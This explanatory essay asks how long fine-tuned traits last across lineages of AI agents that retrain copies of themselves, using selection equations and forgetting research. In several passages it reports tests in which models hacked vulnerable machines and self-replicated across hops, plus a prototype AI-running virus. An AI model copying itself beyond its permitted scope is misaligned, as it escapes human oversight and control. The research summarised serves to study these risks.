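# How long fine-tuned traits last when descendant AI agents retrain themselves

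## Lineages, fine-tuning and what counts as a trait

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model, usually to suit it to a particular job. People do most of it, but an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) can run the same training programs, and the model it trains can be a copy of itself. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a copy of itself to answer letters for an insurance company, and the copy learns to write in short sentences and never promise a payout. Later the company needs a bookkeeper, so the letter-writer fine-tunes a copy of itself on several thousand pages of accounts, none of which contains a customer's question. If a customer then asks the bookkeeper whether a claim will succeed, will it still avoid promising a payout?

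It might decline every time, or never, or one time in five. It might also promise payouts freely at first, then resume the old habit after a handful of reminders, far fewer than the original training needed. Which of these happens matters for the argument in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. That argument relies on variation, retention and differential fitness, and selection cannot build up a trait that retraining removes faster than the trait spreads. Populations of agents that copy and retrain themselves remain hypothetical, so the evidence on how long traits last comes from laboratory training runs and from the many models that people have fine-tuned and published.

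The original agent, the letter-writer and the bookkeeper form a lineage, a chain of models in which each comes from the one before. A round of training is one complete episode of further training on an existing model. One generation can take several rounds. For example, the agent might train the new bookkeeper on accounts and then on tax rules before putting it to work. The chain branches when a parent has several children. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a model tree, with an original general-purpose model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model.

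### What training changes

A language model is a mathematical function that typically has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Training changes the weights by small amounts, many times over. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from what the trainer wants. It then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction. One such move is a gradient step:

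θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The formula has no term for anything the model learned earlier. While the bookkeeper trains on accounts, L measures only how well it handles accounts, so training will change a weight that mattered for declining to promise payouts if the change improves the accounting.

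Kinds of training differ mostly in where the examples come from and what the loss rewards. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The model gets most of its general knowledge from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the pretrained weights and uses example prompts and responses to make the example responses more probable. In the notation of Ogawa and colleagues, it takes weights θ, a dataset D and a configuration c (the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and so on) and returns new weights θ′ = FT(θ, D, c). A child can resemble its parent because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights.

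In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored with a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call these attempts on-policy data because they come from the model being trained. Trainers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

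Each of these methods can either update every weight or train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a small learned correction to the frozen original weights. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter is a separate file until someone merges it into the main weights, so a descendant can be built without it. If the letter-writer's habits are in an adapter, and the agent builds the bookkeeper by attaching a new adapter to the original model, the bookkeeper won't have the payout habit, even though no training step removed it.

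### Three ways to make a descendant

Exact copying duplicates the weights file bit for bit, so no fine-tuned trait can weaken. Tests of self-replicating AI have mostly studied this kind of reproduction. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade had an openly downloadable model copy itself across deliberately vulnerable test computers, with each copy launching the next. The chain made three hops over three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes.

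Measured performance can fall from one generation to the next even when the weights are identical. In a separate series of runs with a larger model, Air and colleagues recorded complete replication in 19% of attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each hop had a different target with a different weakness, and the copies carried the full weights, so the rate probably fell because the later tasks were harder for this model, not because a trait was decaying. Measuring inheritance requires giving parent and child the same test.

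Copying can also go wrong in two ways that matter more for a fine-tuned agent than for a standard one. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent noticed that the model was available on a public website and downloaded it from there without being told to. This makes no difference for an unmodified public model, but if the letter-writer had done it, the download would have had none of its fine-tuning. The second problem is compression, which changes the parent's weights. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with its weights rounded to 4 bits each, in a file of 768 megabytes. Tests are needed to show whether a given trait survives this rounding.

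The bookkeeper is an example of inheritance through weights, in which the child starts from the parent's trained parameters and then takes gradient steps of its own. The child begins with all of the parent's traits but can lose any of them during training. The new training may weaken a trait a little or cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier learning. It may also leave a trait latent, meaning that the trait no longer appears in tests but a little training can bring it back from traces in the weights.

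Ogawa and colleagues give direct evidence that something does come through. For a model m and an example with input x and response y, let S_m(x, y) be the average log-probability per token that m assigns to the response. For two models f and m and a training task τ, they define

δ_τ(f → m) = the average, over examples of task τ, of S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)

A large positive value means that m fits the task much better than f does. If f is the parent of m, the value should be large for the one task that only m has learned and close to zero for every task f had already learned, because m inherited f's fit. A strongly negative value on one of f's tasks would mean that m had forgotten it. Using only these values and no model weights, their main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time across 25 small model trees. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the seven-model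 trees that make up most of the test.

That result is limited evidence about behaviour. The 74% comes from probing the models with the same examples used in training, and a model can assign a sentence a higher probability than its grandparent did without ever producing it in conversation. The result is good evidence that a parent's training has a detectable effect on a child, but much weaker evidence of how large that effect is after ten generations.

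In inheritance through data, the child starts from an older or untouched model and trains on text the parent has produced, without receiving the parent's weights. Engineers usually call this distillation. Suppose the agent builds the bookkeeper by training a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of the letter-writer's letters. Short sentences will probably carry over, since nearly every letter has them. The payout habit will carry over only if enough of the letters deal with claims. Rare behaviour is the most likely to be lost. If the parent does something once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 5,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no instance of it.

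Inheritance through data typically loses traits because the training data omits them, while inheritance through weights typically loses them to overwriting. A latent trait, which has left traces in the parent's weights but no longer affects its outputs, can pass to a child that starts from those weights. It has no obvious route into a child that sees only the outputs, although a model's outputs can carry statistical traces of the model that a human reader would never notice. Inheritance through data can also restore abilities that the parent lost, because the child starts from an older model that may still have them.

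Agents can also pass information to their descendants without any training. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models at Anthropic could set up a working model on unfamiliar hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when the models left notes for later copies of themselves, success rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. This is a strong form of inheritance, but it is stored in a text file. A test of fine-tuned traits has to remove such notes and the agent's standing instructions, or hold them constant. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the weights what the child learned by reading.

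### Trait, expression, retention and transmission rate

A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a style, a belief, a refusal habit or a response to a particular trigger. Declining to promise a payout counts as a trait if it is tested with a fixed list of questions and a fixed rule for what counts as declining, but "caution" alone is too vague to measure. Expression is how often or how strongly a model shows the trait on that test. If the letter-writer declines on 190 of 200 questions about claims, the trait's expression is 95%.

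Retention is the share of that expression left in a model after a later round of training. If the bookkeeper declines on 76 of the same 200 questions, its expression is 38% and its retention is 38/95, or 40%. This figure can overstate how much of the training's effect lasted. If the original agent, before either round, already declined on 30 questions (15%), then fine-tuning added 80 percentage points and 23 of them remain, so retention of the trained part is about 29%. Both figures are legitimate, and a reader needs to know which one a study reports.

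Either figure is imprecise when the test is small. For instance, Air and colleagues' 19% first-hop success rate comes from 9 successes in 47 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 33%. Retention is one such estimate divided by another, so errors in both affect it.

Transmission rate is the share of a set of descendants that still show the trait above a stated threshold. It is easy to confuse with retention because both are percentages and both seem to measure how much of the trait was passed on. Suppose a parent shows a trait in 100% of tests and has 100 children, each after its own round of training. In one population, every child's expression falls to 20%. In the other, 20 children keep the trait in full and 80 lose it entirely. Average retention is 20% in both populations, but with a threshold of 50%, the transmission rate is 0% in the first and 20% in the second.

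| | Every child at 20% | 20 children at 100%, 80 at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Average expression | 20% | 20% |
| Retention, child by child | 20% in each | 100% in 20 children, 0% in 80 |
| Transmission rate, threshold 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Transmission rate, threshold 50% | 0% | 20% |

The two populations have the same average, but the trait is distributed differently within them. If the same change happens again and every child has the same number of offspring, each grandchild in the population where every model weakened will show the trait 4% of the time, which may be impossible to distinguish from noise. In the other population, 4% of the grandchildren will show it all the time. The trait could become common again there if the models that kept it left more descendants than the rest, whereas the uniformly weakened population has no strong carriers that could spread it this way.

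The table also shows that the transmission rate depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% takes the left-hand population from perfect transmission to none, even though the models are the same, so a transmission rate means very little without its threshold. Laboratory studies mostly measure retention, because they tend to train only one child, or a few, for each condition to save computing time. Estimating a transmission rate from retention requires knowing how much children of the same parent differ, which can't be measured from a single training run.

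### Where autonomous replication stands

Researchers have shown most of the parts of self-replication in tests, but as of early December 2026 there is no public report of a self-sustaining population of AI agents, let alone one that retrains its own descendants. Besides the chain that Air and colleagues built, *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype, from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, of a virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects and uses them to find more. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman reported end-to-end replication in simplified tests by GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model, which reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the single steps but could not reliably combine them, though Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would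 be able to by the end of the year. The target machines asked for no password, so they treat the results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". According to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026), critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, which would mean that the model doing the copying was not itself reproducing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", but it covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and so leaves out these newer tests. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) counts AI agents breaking into and out of computer systems as having already happened, and full escape as still hypothetical.

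## How long a trait must last before selection can favour it

A useful trait can fail to spread if copies of the agent lose it when they retrain. Suppose insurers order more copies of the letter-writer than of any other agent because it refuses to promise payouts. If most of those copies lose the habit when they retrain for other work, the extra orders will hardly make it more common. How many copies must keep the habit for it to spread depends on how many extra copies it leads to, and a short calculation gives the break-even point.

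The calculation builds on three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, some variants must reproduce more than others, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents. Hendrycks calls these variation, differential fitness and retention, and argues that AI agents will meet all three. Agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. More accurate, efficient and adaptable agents will probably spread faster. New agents will resemble old ones because developers customise earlier versions, and because agents may imitate their predecessors or design similar successors.

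Hendrycks requires very little resemblance: "as long as there is some similarity, the condition is met". His "retention" is therefore much looser than retention as measured for a single trait. Some similarity may be enough for some kind of evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will last. The bookkeeper shares the letter-writer's grammar, general knowledge and arithmetic, but may still promise payouts to anyone who asks. An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a stricter condition, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that applies to one trait at a time. The trait must help cause differences in how much information individuals leave behind, and variation in that trait must be able to last "without developmental bias". Retraining that regularly pushes descendants away from a trait looks like such a bias.

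Selection can make a trait common only through descendants that still have it, so even a useful trait must gain carriers faster than it loses them to retraining.

### Selection and transmission in one equation

The population geneticist George Price found an equation that keeps the gain and the loss apart. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

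change in z̄ = Cov(f/⟨f⟩, z) + Σₙ xₙ^sel (z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z is an individual's trait value and z̄ is the population average. An individual's fitness f is the rate at which it reproduces, and ⟨f⟩ is the average fitness. In the second part, xₙ^sel is the share of the new generation descended from parents of type n, and z′ₙ is the average trait value among those offspring after any changes.

The first part, the selection term, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Harris calls the second part the mutation term, since in biology mutation makes offspring differ from their parents. For retrained agents, "transmission term" is a better name because it covers everything a round of training does to the trait.

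In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 100 have the payout habit. Let z be 1 for an agent with the habit (a carrier) and 0 for one without. Carriers leave 1.2 offspring each on average, and the other agents leave one each. Before any retraining, the next generation has 1,020 members, of which 120, or 11.8%, come from carriers, so the selection term is about +1.8 percentage points. If retraining then removes the habit from 5% of the carriers' offspring, the transmission term is −0.6 points and the habit rises from 10% to 11.2% of the population. If retraining removes it from 20% of them, the transmission term is −2.4 points and the share falls to 9.4%, even though carriers still leave 1.2 offspring each on average.

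The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds in any population and can't by itself predict whether a trait will spread. It holds even when offspring don't resemble their parents at all. If every child has the population's average value regardless of its parent's, the transmission term exactly cancels the selection term.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of the population that carries the trait. Assume that non-carriers leave one offspring each on average and carriers leave 1 + s. A share r of the carriers' offspring still have the trait after retraining, where r is the transmission rate over a whole generation. Assume for now that an agent either has the trait or lacks it, and can acquire it only from a parent.

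Non-carriers contribute 1 − p to the next generation and carriers contribute (1 + s)p, which makes a total of 1 + sp. Of the carriers' contribution, r(1 + s)p still has the trait. Its new share is therefore

p′ = r(1 + s)p / (1 + sp)

While the trait is rare, sp is close to zero and the share multiplies by about r(1 + s) each generation. A rare trait spreads only if r(1 + s) is greater than 1. As it becomes common, carriers compete more and more with other carriers, so their advantage over the average shrinks while the loss from retraining continues at the same rate. Growth stops when p′ = p, which happens at

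p* = (r(1 + s) − 1) / s

If 95% of carriers' descendants keep the trait in each generation (r = 0.95) and carriers reproduce 20% faster than other agents (s = 0.2), the share of agents with the trait grows by about 14% per generation at first and levels off at 70%. It can't reach 100% because retraining keeps producing agents without the trait. If only 20% keep it (r = 0.2), carriers would have to reproduce more than five times as fast as other agents for the trait to spread.

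| Transmission rate r | Carriers must outreproduce others by more than | Final share if carriers leave 1.2 times as many offspring | Final share if they leave twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 times | 94% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 times | 70% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 1.11 times | 40% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 times | 0% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5 times | 0% | 0% |

Near the threshold, small differences in the transmission rate r can determine whether the trait persists. With a 20% reproductive advantage, the trait needs a rate above 83%. If a laboratory retrains 100 copies of a model and finds the trait in 83 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 89%. Rates in that range can lead to either extinction or a stable presence in more than a third of the population.

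Imperfect transmission also slows a trait that does spread. Starting from one agent in 1,000, a trait with a 20% advantage takes about 35 generations to reach a 35% share if every child inherits it, and about 50 if r is 0.95. A trait can also die out by chance while it is still rare. If the number of carrier offspring per carrier follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent random events) with a mean of 1.14, a single carrier founds a lasting line slightly less than a quarter of the time.

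Since r covers a whole generation, losses from several rounds of training within that generation compound. If each of ten rounds leaves the trait in 90% of the agents that still had it, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35% have it at the end, and carriers need to reproduce nearly 2.9 times as fast as the rest. This figure holds only if every remaining carrier runs the same risk in each round. If only the 10% that lost the trait in the first round were vulnerable, 90% would still have it after ten. Both cases give 90% after one round, so a one-round test can't distinguish them.

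Hendrycks claims that once the basic conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the evolutionary pressure will be. But retention also matters, because a trait that gives its carriers a 20% advantage will persist at r = 0.85 and disappear at r = 0.80. Hendrycks also expects selection to be more intense if AIs adapt rapidly, but agents that adapt by retraining would then go through more rounds of training in which they could lose traits that selection favoured earlier. In answer to a related worry, he points out that even when an AI population changes radically within a year, each version still resembles the one just before it. Almost any given trait could still be lost, since 90% transmission from each version to the next leaves only 35% after ten versions. Nobody has measured s for self-copying agents, so for now the threshold is mostly useful for showing how large an advantage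 an optimistic or alarming scenario requires.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found the same limit in 1971, in work on how self-copying molecules could preserve information. If a molecule is a sequence of L symbols, each copied correctly with probability q, the chance of a perfect copy is q^L. The best sequence, which reproduces σ times as fast as the others, persists only if σq^L > 1, a condition biologists call the error threshold. With r = q^L and 1 + s = σ, this becomes r(1 + s) > 1, and the best sequence's final share is the same p* as above if we ignore the rare errors that recreate it.

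Eigen's version adds a limit on length. With one copying error per 1,000 symbols and a twofold advantage, selection can maintain a sequence of just under 700 symbols at most. Something similar might apply to a complicated trait. If a way of handling claims consists of ten separate habits, each with a 95% chance of surviving retraining, all ten survive together only 60% of the time, and the full set needs a 1.67-fold advantage to persist. Both figures assume that each habit is lost independently. That is doubtful for a neural network, because one round of training changes many weights at once, and related habits may well survive or disappear together.

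A durable trait can also outcompete a more useful one. In the biological model that Harris reviews, a population can do better on a low, broad plateau of fitness than on a tall, narrow peak, because mutation soon carries offspring off the peak. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments on evolving viruses support it. Competing traits in retrained agents can be compared by r(1 + s), the share of offspring that inherit the trait times its effect on reproduction. A trait that doubles reproduction but reaches only 60% of offspring multiplies by 1.2 while rare. A trait that increases reproduction by 40% and reaches 95% of offspring multiplies by 1.33 and will displace the first.

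### Jenkin's objection and the all-or-none answer

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised an early version of this problem in an anonymous review of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He asked what would become of a "sport", a rare and striking variation in a single animal. He imagined a species in which a million are born and ten thousand survive to breed, and gave the sport twice the usual chance of surviving. It would still die before breeding 49 times out of 50. If it did breed, it would almost certainly mate with an ordinary animal, and its hundred young would be intermediate, with 1½ times the usual chance of surviving. Their own young would have 1¼ times the usual chance, and the next generation 1⅛ times. After a few more generations the difference would be too small to notice.

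The University of Utah's *Jenkin's "swamping" argument*, a reading guide for students, credits A. S. Davis with pointing out an error in 1871. Jenkin's arithmetic certainly contains one. Ten thousand survivors form five thousand pairs, so a million births means 200 young per pair, but Jenkin gave his sport only 100. With 200, about two young survive at half strength even without any advantage, then four at a quarter strength in the next generation. Each generation, the number of partial carriers doubles while the variation in each one halves. Although no single animal stands out any more, the population's average keeps the whole original change, and selection can add to it.

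This rescue depends on each child having two parents, and a retrained model normally has one. If every round of training halves a trait's expression, the number of partial carriers doesn't double to make up for it. So Jenkin's argument is stronger against a fine-tuned trait that fades than it was against Darwin's theory.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, blending quickly destroys inherited variation. In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his 1930 book on natural selection, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the two parents' differences from the species average x and y. Under blending, a child's inherited difference is (x + y)/2. If parents mate at random, the variance of that average is half the variance among the parents, so inherited variation halves each generation. Less than a thousandth of it can be as much as ten generations old. Selection would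 have to act on each new variation almost as soon as it appeared.

Gregor Mendel's experiments showed that a gene passes to a child whole or not at all, so a rare gene is not diluted as it is passed on. Fisher showed that this kind of inheritance has no built-in tendency to reduce variation. In a breeding population of n, chance deaths alone would take about 1.4n generations to halve the variation. For a species of a million, that is about 1.4 million generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act.

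The formula for p′ treats a fine-tuned trait like a gene that a child either inherits whole or doesn't inherit at all. Suppose instead that every child keeps 90% of its parent's expression of the trait, and that the reproductive advantage, 20% at full strength, shrinks in proportion. The first carrier's descendants will become about 6.7 times as numerous as an ordinary agent's while they are still a small part of the population. But each of them will show only 12% of the original trait after 20 generations, and about 0.5% after 50. With the same initial advantage and average loss, an all-or-none trait would settle at 40% of the population. Selection can stop a graded trait from fading only if some children keep more of it than their siblings, because otherwise there is no variation to select.

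*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) provides the best direct comparison for fine-tuned traits. Gilestro applied population genetics to small language models and found both patterns of inheritance. Merging models by averaging their weights can dilute a skill that only one parent has, much as Jenkin feared. On hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, an average of three specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while a system that kept all three intact and sent each question to the right one scored 0.50.

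Answer conventions were closer to all-or-none. A model trained to answer a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" cannot also answer it with "1" or "2", and Gilestro likens the two conventions to alternative forms of one gene. Merging parents with opposite conventions did not produce a half-strength version of either. In one test, Gilestro taught pairs of specialists contradictory ways of handling the same ambiguous requests. In the three pairs with the most conflict, the merged models scored 0.02 to 0.16 on those requests, while their parents scored 0.23 to 0.25.

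These merging results concern descendants with two parents. Gilestro tested single-parent inheritance by passing adapters down a line for six generations, with each child learning a new skill on top of its parent's. Accuracy on the first skill went from 0.85 to 0.88. But every child after the first trained on 150 examples of its ancestors' skills as well as 300 of the new one, so the experiment shows that a transmission rate near 1 is achievable when descendants also train on old skills. It provides little evidence about retraining that ignores the old skill, as the bookkeeper's did.

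A trait may also weaken gradually inside the model but disappear from its behaviour all at once. Suppose the letter-writer has a 90% probability of starting its reply with "I can't promise that", and each round of retraining lowers this by 15 percentage points. If the software always picks the most probable reply and the only serious alternative is a promise, tests will find the habit fully intact after one round (75%) and two (60%), but gone after three (45%). Perfect retention over the first two rounds would be a poor guide to the third. If the software instead picks replies at random according to their probabilities, tests of the same model will show the habit fading steadily.

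### Where the premises can fail

The formula assumes that agents get the trait only from a parent. In practice they may learn it again. If every generation trains on customer complaints, many agents may become apologetic whatever their parents were like. Let m be the share of non-carriers' offspring that acquire the trait this way. Then

p′ = (r(1 + s)p + m(1 − p)) / (1 + sp)

With r = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the trait settles at 11.1% of the population even if it brings no advantage. A 20% advantage raises its share to only 11.3%. A trait that descendants rarely inherit can therefore persist indefinitely with almost no help from selection, so finding it in every generation is weak evidence that selection has favoured it. Harris notes more generally that a trait's growth can't be calculated from its carriers' fitness alone, since new carriers may enter from outside.

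Selection can still favour a trait that the weights lose if each generation relearns it. Hendrycks counts reused datasets, architectures and training environments as a form of retention, even when developers train each new AI from scratch. If lineages use different training recipes and pass them on, selection can favour the recipe that produces a useful trait. The relevant transmission rate is then that of the recipe, which can be high even when the weights retain very little.

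The second assumption is that agents retrain every time they reproduce. An exact copy has a transmission rate of 1, and copying is often much quicker than training. Suppose carriers leave 20% more offspring in each round of copying, and agents retrain only after every tenth round. After ten rounds, carriers have multiplied by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, relative to the others. Even if retraining passes the trait to only 20% of offspring, the trait still multiplies by 1.24 over the whole cycle. If agents retrained every round, carriers would need more than a fivefold advantage for the same trait to spread.

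Some lineages may never retrain. If half of all offspring, chosen at random, skip retraining and the rest keep the trait 20% of the time, the overall transmission rate is 0.6, and the advantage the trait needs drops from fivefold to 1.67-fold. The effect is larger if offspring inherit whether they retrain. A line that always makes exact copies keeps all its traits, and it will outgrow the retrained lines unless retraining improves their work enough to compensate. Harris's model of self-designing AIs gives an important role to programs that can produce "locked" copies of themselves. The improvement from retraining might be large in a changing market, since a letter-writing agent that doesn't learn accounting won't get bookkeeping work.

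Finally, agents can inherit a trait that stays latent. A latent payout habit doesn't lead to extra copies of its carrier, so selection can't favour it. Selection also can't remove a harmful trait while it is latent. A behavioural test would count an agent with a latent trait as a non-carrier and so underestimate r.

The error can be large enough to reverse the prediction. Suppose agents that show a trait leave twice as many offspring as others, and that after retraining 20% of those offspring show it, 60% have it in latent form and 20% have lost it. The simple formula gives a growth factor of 0.4 and predicts rapid extinction. Now suppose latent carriers reproduce at the ordinary rate, and that retraining revives the trait in half of their offspring, leaves it latent in 30% and erases it in 20%. The total number of carriers, including latent ones, then grows by about 13% per generation while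 the trait is rare.

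## How later training overwrites what was learned earlier

The break-even calculation takes the transmission rate r as given. For a trait stored in the weights, r depends on how much the next round of training damages the trait, and that damage can be severe. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 problems that add two numbers from 1 to 9, at least one of which is a 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it only on the 17 corresponding problems that include a 2. Its answers to the first set got worse after a single pass through the second, and it soon lost nearly all of them. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

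Roger Ratcliff found similar forgetting in 1990 in networks meant to model human recognition memory. Three years later, Ken McRae and Amy Hetherington titled a paper *Catastrophic Interference Is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks*. That was too optimistic for today's models, but pretraining does help. Language models have already learned an enormous amount when fine-tuning starts, and a new round of training rarely wipes out all of it, though they can still lose a great deal.

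### What one training step does to an older skill

Let L_old be the loss on the old task, and let g_old and g_new be the gradients (slopes) of the old and new losses. A small step on the new task moves the weights by −η g_new, so the old loss changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old loss if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative.

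Take a model with only two weights, a and b, and these losses:

L_old = 5a² + 0.05b²

L_new = ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²

The model does the old task perfectly at a = b = 0 and the new one at a = b = 1. Suppose the old training stopped a little early, at a = 0.2 and b = 0. At that point, g_old is (2, 0) and g_new is (−0.8, −1), so their dot product is −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on the new task will raise the old loss by 0.016, and the exact increase is 0.0163.

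Now suppose the old training ran to completion, so that a = b = 0. At the bottom of the old loss there is no slope, g_old is zero, and the formula predicts no damage at all, whatever the new task is. The true damage is small but not zero. One step moves both weights to 0.01 and raises the old loss by about 0.0005. This remainder comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, write it as

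L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the old loss bends in each direction. In the example the old loss bends 100 times as sharply along a as along b, so the movement in a does 99% of the damage.

Starting at the minimum of the old loss limits the damage only on the first step. After that, g_old is no longer zero, and the second step raises the old loss about three times as much as the first. After 100 steps, both weights have moved 63% of the way to their new values and the old loss is 2.03, about 4,000 times the increase from the first step. If the new task had required changing only b, the same 100 steps would have raised the old loss by just 0.02. A trait can therefore survive a large change in the weights if the change is along directions in which the trait's loss is nearly flat.

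Two experiments support the idea that flatness protects earlier learning. Hu and colleagues measured the average curvature of the earlier tasks along the new task's gradient, as a fraction of each model's own maximum. It was 0.02 for a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters and 0.16 for one with 12 million, though the comparison is rough because the two maximums may differ. They attribute the difference partly to geometry, since two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested the idea more directly by comparing ordinary pretraining with a method that steers training toward flat regions of the loss. In a 60-million-parameter model later fine-tuned on computer code, this method reduced forgetting by 80% at the same fine-tuning loss. However, the models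 had at most 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The slope-and-curvature account explains how overwriting happens, but measuring a few slopes before retraining doesn't reveal much about whether a particular trait will survive a long run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried something similar with individual facts. Their linear model predicted the effect of small changes to the weights almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But five predictions of actual forgetting that they registered in advance all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the linear model.

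### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

In most direct comparisons, SFT damages earlier learning far more than RL does, even though the account above applies to gradients from either.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. A model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They tested old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. RL left these scores almost unchanged. With SFT the scores fell as the new skill improved, and when the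 new skill was mathematics they fell sharply even for a small improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting under either method, and settled on

E_{x∼τ}[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

This is the average KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, on prompts x from the new task τ. If this measure works, an agent could use it to estimate how much its copy had forgotten without testing old skills.

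The evidence for this is weaker for language models than for the toy experiment behind a much-quoted figure. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, a curve based on KL accounts for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The much-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a three-layer network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones and forgot how to classify pictures of clothing. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the 0.96 without mentioning the toy network.

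The toy network was still useful because it allowed hundreds of complete runs. In those runs, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly (R² between 0.34 and 0.58), as expected from the curvature account. Training steps that caused a larger KL shift also tended to align more closely with the direction that raised the loss on the old task. KL may therefore predict forgetting because it tracks movement in directions that raise that loss.

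Why would RL produce a smaller shift? Suppose that, when asked for the total of an invoice, a model gives a wrong total 60% of the time, the right total in a sentence 30% of the time and the right total in a table 10% of the time. RL samples these answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it removes the wrong totals and leaves the rest in proportion, the model ends up with 75% sentences and 25% tables. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest always-correct distribution to the original one, with a KL divergence of 0.92 in this example. An SFT dataset in which every answer is a table would pull the model to 100% tables, a divergence of 2.30, for exactly the same accuracy. (The proof uses KL in the opposite direction from their predictor. In the toy network that version did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

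On this view, SFT on the right examples should cause as little forgetting as RL. In the toy network, SFT on correct labels chosen to minimise the KL shift caused less forgetting than RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the main finding with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on following instructions, general-knowledge questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and then tested it on everything else, including two sets of safety tests. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

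| Model and new task | Gain on new task, SFT | Gain on new task, RL | Average loss elsewhere, SFT | Average loss elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
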